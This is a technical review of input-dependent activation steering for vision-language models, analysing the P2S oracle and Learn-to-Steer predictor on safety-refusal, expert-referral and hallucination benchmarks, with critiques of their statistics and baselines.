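The double bar joins two texts. $T_X^{+}$ contains the wanted behaviour and $T_X^{-}$ the unwanted one. The model processes each text as if it were its own output, and P2S takes the difference between the last-token activations.

Three types of prompt pair cover the whole benchmark: harmful activities, legal or financial advice, and health advice. In pairs for harmful activities, one text treats the request as harmful and the other treats it as safe. In the other two types, one text treats the question as a matter for a human expert and the other as a matter for an AI.

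P2S is an oracle because choosing the prompt pair requires knowing what kind of answer is right. Parekh and colleagues get this information from the benchmark's category labels, which are unavailable in ordinary use. P2S also has to process two extra, longer inputs for every request. They therefore report P2S as a reference point and train a small network to predict its vectors.

### What an average keeps and loses

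Suppose the vector for a refusal is (1, 0) and the vector for a referral is (0, 1). If three quarters of requests call for a refusal and the rest call for a referral, the mean vector across requests is (0.75, 0.25). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the refusal vector and 0.32 with the referral vector.

Averaging therefore matters little for harmful requests. The tax question, however, gets a push three times as strong toward refusal as toward referral, and raising the steering strength doesn't change that ratio. At a strength of 4, the push toward referral would reach its full value of 1, but the push toward refusal would be 3.

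The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions. In POPE, half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". Suppose the vector is (0.2, 1) when the answer is "yes" and (0.2, −1) when it is "no". The first number represents whatever correct answers have in common, and the second represents the answer itself. The mean is (0.2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with either vector. The part that distinguishes "yes" from "no" has cancelled, so scaling the mean cannot restore it.

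### How much the input could add

The mean is still the best single approximation to the individual vectors, if squared distance is the measure of error. Write $\mu = \mathbb{E}[z]$ for the mean. For any fixed vector $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|z - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu - v\|^2$$

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, $2\,\mathbb{E}[z - \mu] \cdot (\mu - v)$, but this is zero because $\mathbb{E}[z] = \mu$. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $v$, so the error is smallest when $v = \mu$.

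Now suppose a predictor can use some information $C$ about the request, such as the model's activation just before it starts to answer. The same argument applies separately to each value of $C$, so the best prediction is the conditional mean $m(C) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid C]$. The error of the fixed mean then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|z - \mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z - m(C)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|m(C) - \mu\|^2$$

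The first part is the error that remains even with the best possible use of $C$. The second part is the largest reduction in error that using the input can achieve. It is the variance of the conditional mean, or how much the average vector changes with $C$.

In the refusal and referral example, the fixed mean has an error of 0.375. If $C$ reveals the kind of request, the error falls to zero, a gain of 0.375. Suppose instead that $C$ only splits requests into two halves, one all harmful and the other an even mix of both kinds. The best predictions are then (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the gain is 0.125, a third of the maximum. If $C$ is unrelated to the kind of request, the gain is zero, however much the vectors differ.

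Input-level steering is therefore justified only if the vectors vary a lot and that variation can be predicted from information available before the model answers. Squared distance measures only how closely a predicted vector matches the P2S vector, and that match may be a poor guide to how the steered model behaves.

### Two fixed averages against P2S

Parekh and colleagues compare P2S with two fixed vectors on MM-SafetyBench. The mixed mean is the average of the P2S vectors from all three types of prompt pair. The harm-only mean is the average of the vectors produced when the harmful-activity pair is used for every request, including the financial ones. They build both from 80% of the 1,531 requests and test on the remaining 20%, about 306 requests.

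The unsafe score is the share of replies whose probability of being unsafe exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. If the thresholds are evenly spaced up to 1, a reply with a probability of 0.6 counts as a fifth of an unsafe reply, because 0.6 exceeds only a fifth of the thresholds. The referral score is the share of replies to legal, financial and health questions that contain a phrase such as "consult with" or "a financial advisor". Gemini 2.0 Flash rates the relevance and coherence of replies to give a quality score from 0 to 9.

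| Steering | LLaVA-1.5, unsafe | LLaVA-1.5, referral | LLaVA-1.5, quality | Qwen2-VL, unsafe | Qwen2-VL, referral | Qwen2-VL, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 | 0.287 | 0.184 | 7.23 |
| Safety instruction | 0.248 | 0.197 | 7.34 | 0.073 | 0.289 | 5.68 |
| Random vector | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 | 0.204 | 0.013 | 7.91 |
| Mixed mean | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 | 0.093 | 0.408 | 7.61 |
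| Harm-only mean | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 | 0.046 | 0.316 | 7.62 |
| P2S (oracle) | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 | 0.047 | 0.565 | 7.95 |

As expected from how the two averages are computed, the mixed mean produces more referrals than the harm-only mean on both models but prevents fewer unsafe replies. P2S is about as good as the harm-only mean on safety and better than the mixed mean on referrals.

For harmfulness alone, however, one fixed pair does as well as the oracle. On LLaVA-1.5 the harm-only mean is better by 0.005, equivalent to one or two replies out of 306, and on Qwen2-VL the difference is 0.001. Someone who only wants the model to stop giving harmful instructions gains nothing from P2S in this test.

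The case for P2S therefore depends on the referrals, and the sample is small. The referral scores are multiples of 1/76, so the test included 76 such questions. LLaVA-1.5 made 29 referrals with P2S, 25 with the mixed mean, 21 with the harm-only mean and 19 without steering. P2S's leads of four and eight referrals over the two means could be due to chance. The Qwen2-VL results are better evidence, with 43 referrals for P2S, 31 for the mixed mean and 24 for the harm-only mean.

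Matching phrases can also overcount mentions of human experts, because the list includes "provide guidance" and "providing advice", which a model could use about its own advice. It's unsurprising that P2S makes the model mention experts, since the contrast pair for these questions is about them. The score doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the advice.

However, the scores understate how the harm-only mean affects answers to ordinary questions. Parekh and colleagues give an example in which the model has to offer financial advice based on a phrase in the image. With the harm-only mean, it describes a large sailing ship, warns against risky investments and mentions "potential harm to one's well-being", but never suggests an adviser. They noticed this alarmed tone in many replies to harmless questions. Such a reply counts as safe and is penalized only for not referring the user to an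 adviser.

The random vector, scaled to the length of the P2S vectors, serves as a control. On LLaVA-1.5 it lowers the unsafe score from 0.276 to 0.183, about four fifths of the improvement from the mixed mean. Much of the mixed mean's effect there may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from its direction. The harm-only mean and P2S do far better than the random vector, so their directions matter.

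The safety instruction tells the model to refuse harmful requests and refer legal, financial and health questions to an expert. It works fairly well on Qwen2-VL but greatly reduces quality, and it barely works on LLaVA-1.5. This comparison is a little unfair to prompting, because P2S uses the known category of each request. A fairer baseline would also choose the instruction by category.

### When the right vector is zero

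Some requests need no steering. Parekh and colleagues tested this on VLGuard, which contains both safe and unsafe requests, by setting the target vector to zero for every safe one. Including those zeros in an average shortens the vector without changing its direction, so the mean over all requests and the mean over only the unsafe ones become the same method.

Mean steering cut LLaVA-1.5's unsafe score from 0.030 to 0.014, but only 5.2% of its replies to safe requests stayed word for word the same. Exact matching is a strict test, since a reworded reply can be just as useful. But Gemini generally preferred the replies from the trained predictor, which left most replies to safe requests unchanged. In a published example, mean steering also makes the model treat a safe request as harmful.

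This problem doesn't require a second direction, though, because a switch like AutoSteer's addresses it with a single vector.

### Vectors for the same behaviour are alike

Parekh and colleagues also found that P2S vectors from the same type of prompt pair had very high cosine similarity on average, while vectors from different types had very low similarity. This fits the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and explains why the mixed mean suits neither behaviour well.

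The mean vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with the individual vectors. In the example, the average is 0.79, even though the similarity for referrals is only 0.32. The mean vector can therefore be a poor match for the less common behaviour even when the average similarity is 0.73.

The high similarity within each type also suggests a much simpler method than a separate vector for every input. One could average the vectors separately for harmful activities, legal or financial advice, and health advice, then use the average that matches the request:

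$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \mu_{k(X)}$$

Here $k(X)$ is the request's category. These three vectors might do nearly as well as P2S if they were chosen using the same category labels. Parekh and colleagues do not include this baseline, so their safety results are stronger evidence for choosing among a few directions than for computing a new one for each request.

There is some variation within a type, and it isn't all noise. When Parekh and colleagues used the harmful-activity pair for every request, the resulting vectors still tended to group by topic. This is less obvious than it sounds, because the appended texts were identical and the subtraction should remove whatever the image and question contribute to both activations. If an activation were simply a sum of a part from the request and a part from the appended text,

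$$h(X, T^{\pm}) = a(X) + b(T^{\pm})$$

then $a(X)$ would cancel and every request would give the same vector, $b(T^{+}) - b(T^{-})$. The topic survives because attention and the nonlinear layers combine the two. Calling fraud harmful changes the activation slightly differently from calling malware harmful.

The evidence for the grouping is a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional points on a page, keeping near neighbours together where possible. Such plots can exaggerate clusters, and this one shows considerable overlap. Still, it supports the idea that a predictor could learn something about these vectors from the request. It doesn't show that including the topic in the vector improves steering, and the harm-only mean, which averages the topics away, was as good as P2S at preventing harmful replies.

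### Agreement between vectors as a warning sign

Khayatan and colleagues found that averaged fine-tuning shifts worked less well when the individual vectors disagreed, and research on text-only models shows a similar pattern. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested mean steering on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For about a third of the questions, the vector made Llama 2 less inclined to give the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and was lower where the individual activation differences had high cosine similarity with their mean.

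Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, with or without instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour steered about equally well across prompt types, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. Rewording a fixed prompt pair may therefore do little to improve steering when a behaviour has no consistent direction.

The pattern also holds for newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how much the preference for the wanted answer rises as the steering strength increases, for six models and 38 datasets. Agreement with the mean had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with this measure, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, at 0.69 to 0.82:

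$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the mean difference. The denominator is the sum, over all dimensions, of the activation variances within the wanted and unwanted examples. Anyone planning to use a fixed vector can compute both measures from the contrast pairs before steering.

A low value is a reason to doubt the mean, but it does not by itself suggest that input-level steering will work. Random noise lowers agreement just as much as several distinct behaviours do, and a predictor can learn only the behaviours. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions, so the link to free-form answers about images is untested.

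Truthfulness may take several distinct forms. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDEEA* that a truthful answer can be a confident statement, a careful hedge or a refusal. In one attention head of Llama 2, they found that activations for truthful answers formed more than one cluster, and that a single mean shift moved the activations for untruthful answers into only part of the region those clusters covered. Their method clusters both sets of activations, pairs the clusters, and picks a direction for each input.

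On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 refused to answer 31% of the time with the mean direction and 8% with IDEEA. The combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 0.51 to 0.79. But SEA, which applies the same projections to every input, scored 0.87 on that model. Averaged over six models, the relative gain over no steering was 34% for IDEEA and 17% for SEA. Choosing a direction for each input therefore seems to help in general, but it isn't always the best option.

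### On POPE, the oracle contains the answer

For yes-or-no questions about objects, Parekh and colleagues use the correct answer to build the contrast pair. They force the model to begin with the correct word, "yes" or "no", and let it finish the sentence, then do the same with the wrong word. Asked "Is there a couch in the image?" about a picture of a skier, the model says there is no couch and describes the skier when forced to begin with "no", and says there is a couch in the snow when forced to begin with "yes". P2S averages the activations over each whole answer, including the forced word, and subtracts one average from the other.

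The table gives accuracy in percent. Each row has about 600 test questions.

| Model | Absent objects | Unsteered | Random vector | Mean | P2S (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Random | 82.73 | 82.38 | 84.29 | 89.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Popular | 80.40 | 80.36 | 82.11 | 88.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Adversarial | 76.82 | 75.77 | 76.36 | 82.58 |
| Qwen2-VL | Random | 91.75 | 92.22 | 91.75 | 99.06 |
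| Qwen2-VL | Popular | 89.26 | 88.49 | 88.18 | 99.06 |
| Qwen2-VL | Adversarial | 87.86 | 86.23 | 87.09 | 98.91 |

The mean steering vector helps little, as expected if "yes" and "no" cancel out in the average. At best, it leads to about ten more questions being answered correctly, and it never improves results on Qwen2-VL.

P2S reaches 99% accuracy on Qwen2-VL, but its vector includes the difference between a correct "yes" and an incorrect "no", or the reverse, so adding it to the activations gives the model the answer. The result shows that a vector at one layer can inject an answer, not that the model perceives the image any better. A simple check would be to build the vectors with the wrong answer labelled as correct. If accuracy then fell close to zero, the vector would be determining the answer regardless of the picture.

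P2S isn't a reliable upper limit either. LLaVA-1.5 still gets about one in six adversarial questions wrong even when the correct answer is built into its steering vector. Higher steering strengths made the results worse, partly because the replies stopped beginning with a clear "yes" or "no".

Parekh and colleagues also report F1 scores, but these add no information because every one equals $2A/(1+A)$, where $A$ is the accuracy. The F1 formula gives this value if precision is 100% and recall equals accuracy. LLaVA-1.5's unsteered F1 of 90.55% on random objects is impossible under the usual definition. When half the correct answers are "yes" and accuracy is 82.73%, F1 can't exceed about 85%. The F1 scores therefore can't be used to tell whether steering made the model say "yes" or "no" more often.

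Predictors that replaced the two oracles would also have very different tasks. In the safety experiment, the predictor has to recognise whether a request is about crime, money or health, which is probably easy from the model's activations. On POPE, it has to determine whether the object is in the picture, which is the same question the model is asked, so it can help only if the activations contain evidence about the object that the model does not use.

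### A fixed vector doesn't have to be an average

Other fixed vectors may still work even though the mean fails on POPE. Shi and colleagues optimise a single vector on one image, which they chose because the model's captions for it varied most in quality. They adjust the vector to make a better description of the image more likely and a worse one less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference vector. They then add the optimised vector to the image tokens of every new input.

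This raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy on COCO images from 79.83% to 86.29%. In Parekh and colleagues' experiment, the average rose from 79.98% without steering to 80.92% with the mean and 86.83% with P2S, an oracle that had access to the answers. The test questions and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough, but the fixed vector came close to P2S without access to the answers. VTI's fixed vectors also came close, at 86.5%.

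The optimised vector also lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 28.8%, while recall fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. In the same paper, using a separate vector for each image lowered that share only to 47.8%. The scores for these separate vectors are identical to those listed for an earlier method that doesn't optimise its vectors, so the gap probably reflects optimisation more than the choice between one fixed vector and a separate vector for each image.

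The derivation for the mean is consistent with this. The mean is the fixed vector closest to the P2S vectors, and on POPE those mostly encode "yes" or "no". A vector optimised for good descriptions doesn't have to resemble the P2S vectors. It might, for example, make the model rely more on the image, which would help with both kinds of question.

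## Learn-to-Steer: predicting the vector from the input

P2S needs someone to specify what kind of answer a request calls for before it can select a contrast pair. Learn-to-Steer (L2S) instead uses a small network to predict the P2S vector from the model's activation on the plain request. Parekh and colleagues train this network on requests whose categories they know, using the P2S vectors as targets. After training, L2S needs no category label, and the model doesn't have to process the two extended inputs.

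### From one activation to one vector

The model first reads the image and the question as usual. L2S takes the activation of the last prompt token at a chosen layer, which Parekh and colleagues call the input context. This token comes after everything else in the prompt, so attention can already have gathered information from both the image and the question into it. Write $c_X$ for this activation. A two-layer network turns it into a steering vector, which L2S adds to every token the model generates, at one middle layer:

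$$g(c) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 c + b_1) + b_2, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g(c_X)$$

The matrix $W_1$ compresses the activation to 100 numbers. The function $\phi$ is either ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or tanh, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. $W_2$ then expands the result to the full length of an activation. Activations in LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 numbers, so the network has about 820,000 weights, roughly one for every 8,500 in the model.

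This example uses invented activations of two numbers each and a bottleneck of two units instead of 100. The first number, $x$, is high when a request involves crime, and the second, $y$, is high when it involves money or health. The units compute $\max(0,\ 0.3x - 0.1y)$ and $\max(0,\ 0.3y - 0.1x)$. $W_2$ turns the first unit's output into a push towards refusal, in the direction (1, 0), and the second's into a push towards referral, in the direction (0, 1).

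| Request | Activation | Bottleneck | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bomb | (3, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Save on taxes | (1, 3) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Hide income from the tax office | (3, 3) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |

Mean steering would give all three requests the same vector. L2S gives each of the first two a vector suited to its kind of request and gives the third a blend, which may or may not be desirable.

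Every vector L2S predicts is a combination of the 100 columns of $W_2$ plus the constant $b_2$. DACO similarly combines directions from a dictionary, but the directions in L2S are far fewer, have no names, and are trained only to reproduce P2S vectors.

The network runs once per request, and the vector then stays the same for the whole answer. One pass through its 820,000 weights takes very little computation compared with the billions of operations the model performs for each token, although Shi and colleagues count L2S among methods with noticeable overhead during use. A more practical drawback is that L2S, unlike ASTRA, can't react if an answer starts safely and then becomes unsafe.

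Taken literally, the rule also leaves the first word of the answer unsteered, because the model predicts that word from the last prompt token. This hardly matters for a long reply about hacking. But on POPE the first word is usually the answer, so the experiment presumably steered the last prompt token too. Khayatan and colleagues had the same problem with short answers.

### Training the predictor

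The network learns by making its output close to the P2S vector $z_X$ for each training request:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\big\|z_X - g(c_X)\big\|^2$$

Parekh and colleagues used a modified version of this loss because it generalised slightly better, though the plain version also worked well. They trained for 100 passes over the data, in batches of 64.

Learn-to-Steer runs Semi-NMF or singular value decomposition on the training vectors to find a small set of directions that can be combined to approximate them. It uses these directions, rather than random numbers, as the initial columns of $W_2$, which made training more stable.

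For safety on LLaVA-1.5, L2S reads the context at layer 30 and steers at layer 15. It can read at a later layer than it steers because the model finishes processing the prompt before generating the tokens that L2S steers. For POPE, L2S reads and steers at layer 14. All but the earliest reading layers gave usable predictions for safety, with deeper layers slightly better, and any reading layer from 8 to 24 worked on POPE.

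Researchers can tune the steering layer and the contrast prompts with P2S alone, before training any network. To choose the layer for safety, Parekh and colleagues steered the model on 200 training requests at each of 11 layers and counted replies containing words such as "harmful" or "dangerous". In the main safety comparison, they set each method to the largest steering strength that kept its quality rating within 10% of the unsteered model's. The strength for L2S was 2.2 in that comparison and 1 on POPE.

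Training takes 10 to 20 seconds for safety and about a minute for hallucination on one 24-gigabyte GPU, and a CPU would also be enough. Collecting the activations takes longer, because the multimodal model has to process each training request with both appended texts. Neither step computes gradients through that model, so the method needs less memory than fine-tuning.

### Refusals and referrals on MM-SafetyBench

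The test uses the same 306 or so held-out requests as the comparison of P2S with fixed averages. Lower unsafe scores and higher referral scores are better.

| Steering | LLaVA-1.5, unsafe | LLaVA-1.5, referral | Qwen2-VL, unsafe | Qwen2-VL, referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.184 |
| Safety instruction | 0.248 | 0.197 | 0.073 | 0.289 |
| Random vector | 0.183 | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.013 |
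| Mixed mean | 0.161 | 0.329 | 0.093 | 0.408 |
| Harm-only mean | 0.089 | 0.276 | 0.046 | 0.316 |
| L2S | 0.082 | 0.395 | 0.058 | 0.592 |
| P2S (oracle) | 0.094 | 0.382 | 0.047 | 0.565 |

Parekh and colleagues report that L2S outperforms all other baselines on LLaVA for all behaviours. This is true of the averages, but its lead over the harm-only mean on unsafe replies is 0.007, or about two replies. Their significance test, which compares the underlying probabilities that replies are unsafe, gives p = 0.75, so a gap at least this large would occur about three times in four if the two methods were equally safe. L2S does differ significantly from the mixed mean, the random vector and no steering (p < 0.01 for each).

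On Qwen2-VL, the harm-only mean beats Learn-to-Steer, 0.046 to 0.058, a difference of about four replies. This contradicts the claim that Learn-to-Steer beats every baseline on every score, though this gap is also small enough to be noise.

L2S does slightly better than P2S on three of the four scores, but a difference of 0.01 means little in this table. L2S is trained to copy P2S, so there is no obvious reason for it to do better, except perhaps that predicting an average smooths out some noise in the individual vectors. Chance is a more likely explanation, and for unsafe replies on LLaVA the test gives p = 0.45.

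L2S has a clearer advantage on referrals, at least with Qwen2-VL. Of the 76 questions that called for a referral, Qwen2-VL gave one on 45 with L2S, 31 with the mixed mean and 24 with the harm-only mean. LLaVA gave one on 30, 25 and 21, respectively. If the replies are treated as independent samples, L2S's leads on Qwen2-VL are probably real (p is about 0.02 against the mixed mean and below 0.001 against the harm-only mean), but its leads on LLaVA are not established (p is about 0.4 against the mixed mean and 0.12 against the harm-only mean). Parekh and colleagues call the harm-only mean "significantly worse" at referrals on LLaVA but report no test for that score.

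L2S is arguably the best compromise on Qwen2-VL, because it nearly matches the harm-only mean on safety and makes almost twice as many referrals. On LLaVA, this test doesn't reliably distinguish L2S from the harm-only mean on either score.

The comparison also omits a simpler baseline, which would compute one average vector per category and use a small classifier to choose among them. If L2S did no better than this baseline, its network would be doing little more than sorting requests into three groups.

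### How the judges score a reply

Llama Guard, the safety judge, is instructed to label a reply unsafe only if the reply lists several actionable steps for a harmful activity. A reply with one useful hint can therefore pass as safe.

The judge's prompt also includes four worked examples. One of the safe ones begins "Hacking into government is a dangerous and illegal activity. It is not recommended," and one published L2S reply consists of exactly those two sentences. The example probably came from a steered model, so the judge may be unusually likely to rate this style of refusal as safe. That would help both L2S and the harm-only mean, since both use the same kind of contrast pair, but it could exaggerate their advantage over an unsteered model.

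For the quality rating, Gemini judges whether a reply is coherent and names the activity in the image. It is instructed to ignore whether the reply gives specific steps, so the rating doesn't measure helpfulness. That makes sense for harmful requests, but a reply to a question about savings could get full marks without containing any advice. On LLaVA, L2S scored 6.56 out of 9, compared with 6.92 without steering.

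### Compared with a written instruction

Asking for the same behaviour in words needs no training data and no access to activations.

On LLaVA-1.5, where the safety instruction hardly works, L2S is far better on both scores. This gap may be due as much to the limits of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, as to the limits of prompting.

On Qwen2-VL the instruction comes closer to matching L2S, which prevents only about five more unsafe replies. L2S has a larger lead in referrals, 45 against 22, and in quality, which the instruction lowers considerably. Newer models might follow the instruction even better, and Parekh and colleagues tried only one wording.

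The random vector cut Qwen2-VL's referrals to one in 76, yet the model's quality rating rose to 7.91, higher than with no steering. Because the rating rose even though noise had disrupted the answers, a high rating is weak evidence that steering leaves answers intact.

### Leaving safe requests alone

In the VLGuard test of Parekh and colleagues, the target vector for every safe request is zero, so the network has to learn to leave the replies to those requests unchanged. With its predicted vectors, 87.4% of LLaVA's replies to safe requests stayed word for word the same, compared with 5.2% under mean steering.

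Unlike AutoSteer, the network has no switch that turns it off completely. To leave a reply unchanged, it only has to make its output small enough that the same word still ranks first at each step. Even so, about one safe reply in eight changed, though some of those changes may be harmless rewordings.

This is the clearest advantage of L2S over mean steering, and the gap is far too large to be chance. However, the comparison doesn't include a mean vector with a switch, which might do as well. Steering also lowered the average quality rating on VLGuard from 7.61 to 6.28, a drop of 17%, which is well beyond the 10% limit in the main safety test.

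### Yes-or-no questions about objects

On POPE, the network has to predict a vector that contains the correct answer. Suppose, as before, that the vector is (0.2, 1) when the answer is "yes" and (0.2, −1) when it is "no". If the activation suggests a 90% chance of "yes", the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is

$$0.9 \times (0.2,\ 1) + 0.1 \times (0.2,\ -1) = (0.2,\ 0.8)$$

At 50%, the second number is zero and L2S doesn't push towards either answer. So L2S behaves here like a probe for whether the object is present, and its push grows with the probe's confidence.

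In the first version of the paper, L2S raised LLaVA's accuracy from 84.13% to 87.71% with random absent objects, from 80.24% to 83.83% with popular ones and from 76.98% to 79.16% with adversarial ones. These gains are 62%, 44% and 34% of the oracle's gains. This share shrinks as the questions get harder, as expected if the predictor depends on evidence in the model's own activations. The mean vector lowered accuracy on all three sets.

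The obvious control would be an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations and answers. If it were equally accurate, steering would add only a sentence after the "yes" or "no" on these questions.

In the revised tests, a plain prompt also did slightly better than steering on one POPE subset. When Parekh and colleagues added "Examine the image carefully and answer:" to the prompt, the model scored 83.35%, compared with 82.58% with steering. The difference is only about five questions, but the prompt required no training on POPE answers.

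Fixed vectors also do well on POPE. VTI and the single optimised vector of Shi and colleagues both averaged more than 86% on LLaVA, while L2S averaged 83.6% in the first version. The test questions differ, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the fixed vectors used as baselines in the L2S experiments are plain averages, which are easy to beat on POPE. On their project page, Parekh and colleagues say more modestly that L2S reduces hallucinations "to some extent".

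### An F1 score that repeats the accuracy

The F1 scores for L2S have the same fault as those for P2S. Each equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. On random objects, $a = 0.8771$ gives 0.9345, which matches the published figure. A script could produce these scores by marking each answer right or wrong and then treating "right" as the correct label for every question.

The published scores for L2S aren't enough to calculate the model's precision and recall. An ordinary F1 score would have helped. For example, Shi and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.49% and an F1 of 82.28% for unsteered LLaVA on random objects. Because half the correct answers are "yes", we can calculate from these scores that precision was about 89% and recall about 77%, so the model said "no" too often.

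### Whether test images also appear in training

Parekh and colleagues split the POPE data into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, but don't mention keeping each image's questions in the same part. Each subset has six questions per image. If they split the questions at random, the chance that none of the other five questions about a test question's image are in the training part is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%, so the predictor would have been trained on nearly every test image.

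Whole questions might overlap as well. The three subsets differ only in how they choose absent objects, so the "yes" questions could be the same in all three. If the training data pooled the subsets, the predictor may have been trained on some of the test questions and their answers. A network with 820,000 weights and a few thousand training questions could memorise some of them. This doesn't show that the gains are spurious, but splitting the data by image would be an easy check.

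### Captions and the swapped CHAIR columns

For captions, Parekh and colleagues list LLaVA's CHAIR scores as 17.31 per sentence and 52.80 per object. With L2S, these scores fall to 16.10 and 51.80. The column labels are almost certainly swapped, because Shi and colleagues measured 53.0 per sentence and 14.0 per object for the same model, and other groups report similar values.

The labels as printed would also require very strange captions. About 83 of every 100 captions would contain no invented object. If each of those mentioned four real objects, they would contain 332 real mentions in total. For invented objects to be 52.8% of all mentions, the other 17 captions would need about 22 invented objects each, though captions average 80 words.

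With the labels exchanged, L2S lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 52.8% to 51.8%. That is a difference of five captions out of 500, which could easily be chance. VTI's fixed vectors lowered the share by about 15 points in their own test. With L2S, recall rose from 71.2% to 73.5% and the captions stayed about the same length, so it did no visible harm.

Gemini chose the steered caption in 64.2% of cases, which is too large a majority to be chance. Its choices may reflect improvements outside the 80 kinds of object that CHAIR covers. But automatic judges can favour an answer because of its position, and the description of the test doesn't mention varying the order.

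The small effect on CHAIR isn't surprising if the predictor learned from POPE, the only source of hallucination pairs that Parekh and colleagues describe. A vector that pushes the model towards "yes" or "no" wouldn't obviously help in the middle of a caption.

### L2S on text-only models

A second group has tested the method, though only on text. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, trained separate L2S predictors for 13 behaviours, using multiple-choice questions with one wanted and one unwanted answer. They measured steerability, the slope of

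$$m(\alpha) = \log p_\alpha(\text{wanted}) - \log p_\alpha(\text{unwanted})$$

as the strength $\alpha$ goes from −1.5 to 1.5. If $m$ rises from −1 to 2 over that range in a straight line, the steerability is 1. A negative value means that the vector pushes the wrong way.

L2S clearly beat the mean vector here, with an average steerability of 2.10 against 1.26 on Llama 2 7B and 1.89 against 1.49 on Qwen1.5-14B. On Llama 2, it moved answers in the right direction on 90% of questions, compared with 75% for the mean vector. L2S still did better when Gadgil and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, although the predictor had not been trained on such prompts. On Qwen1.5, however, its advantage was small when the user's message discouraged the behaviour (1.06 against 0.94).

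L2S's advantage over the mean vector disappeared for open-ended safety, where the score compares the probabilities of a complete safe answer and a complete unsafe one. On Llama 2, L2S scored −0.06 and the mean vector scored −0.05. On Qwen1.5, they scored 5.15 and 5.04. Both gaps were smaller than the margins of error.

The answer format may explain the contrast. The wanted answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, "(A)" or "(B)". If that letter varies between questions, averaging cancels it out, while a predictor can learn which letter is right for each question. This would be the same situation as on POPE. In open-ended safety, the wanted answers are more alike, so an average is already enough, much as the harm-only mean is on MM-SafetyBench.

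Gadgil and colleagues also question using one steering layer for every input. For the mean vector on Llama 2, the best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers from the best layer overall. They trained another small network to choose the layer from the text of the prompt, which raised the steerability of L2S from 2.10 to 2.36 on Llama 2 and from 1.89 to 2.07 on Qwen1.5. They have not tried this on multimodal models.

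### Labelled data and new behaviours

L2S needs labels during training, but not when the model is in use. For safety, someone has to decide how each kind of request should be answered, write a contrast pair for each kind, and label the training requests. Parekh and colleagues trained on about 1,225 MM-SafetyBench requests. For POPE, they needed the correct answer to every training question.

The safety test requests come from the same 12 scenarios as the training requests and have the same format, a generated picture with a phrase printed underneath. So the results don't show how the predictor would handle a harmful request in an unfamiliar format, such as a screenshot of a conversation. AutoSteer's probe did well on data like its training set but poorly when the harmful words moved into the image. A predictor that reads a single activation could fail similarly.

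L2S also can't steer toward a kind of response that is missing from its training data. Suppose a user in distress needs a warm reply and a crisis line, but the training data contain only refusals and referrals. L2S will still output a vector, made from the directions it learned for those two. Because it is trained with a squared-error loss, it has no way to indicate that the request is unlike anything in training.

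Parekh and colleagues report some failures on familiar kinds of request. One steered reply is harmless but describes things unrelated to the image. Another discusses how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, then ends by discouraging it. Steered captions still sometimes mention objects that aren't in the image. The researchers saw the same kinds of failure with every steering method they tried.

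Adding a behaviour requires writing another contrast pair, labelling examples, computing their P2S vectors and retraining the network. Retraining takes under a minute, so most of the work is deciding what a good answer looks like and finding enough requests that call for the behaviour.

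## Retrieved vectors and prompt-conditioned modules

Learn-to-Steer uses a small trained network to turn an input into a steering vector, but other rules could do this too. Gadgil and colleagues point out that switching a fixed vector $v$ on and off is a special case of such a rule, one that returns $v$ when a request meets some condition and zero otherwise. A method can also store several vectors and retrieve the one that suits the question, blend stored vectors in proportions that depend on the activation, or compute the correction from prompts that describe the wanted behaviour.

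### A database of four truthfulness vectors

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval to reduce hallucination. Its method, DMAS, groups questions about images from two benchmarks, AMBER and SEED, into four clusters by meaning. DMAS pairs each question with its correct answer and a wrong one. The wrong answer is the opposite answer for a yes-or-no question and a random wrong option for a multiple-choice question.

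The model then processes each image and question with both answers, and DMAS records the output of every attention head at the last token. The truthfulness vector for cluster $C_k$ is the average difference:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{j \in C_k} \big(a_j^{+} - a_j^{-}\big)$$

Yin and colleagues say they apply principal component analysis to $D_k$ to reduce noise. Since $D_k$ is already an average, they presumably mean the individual differences, and the result would again depend on whether they centre those differences.

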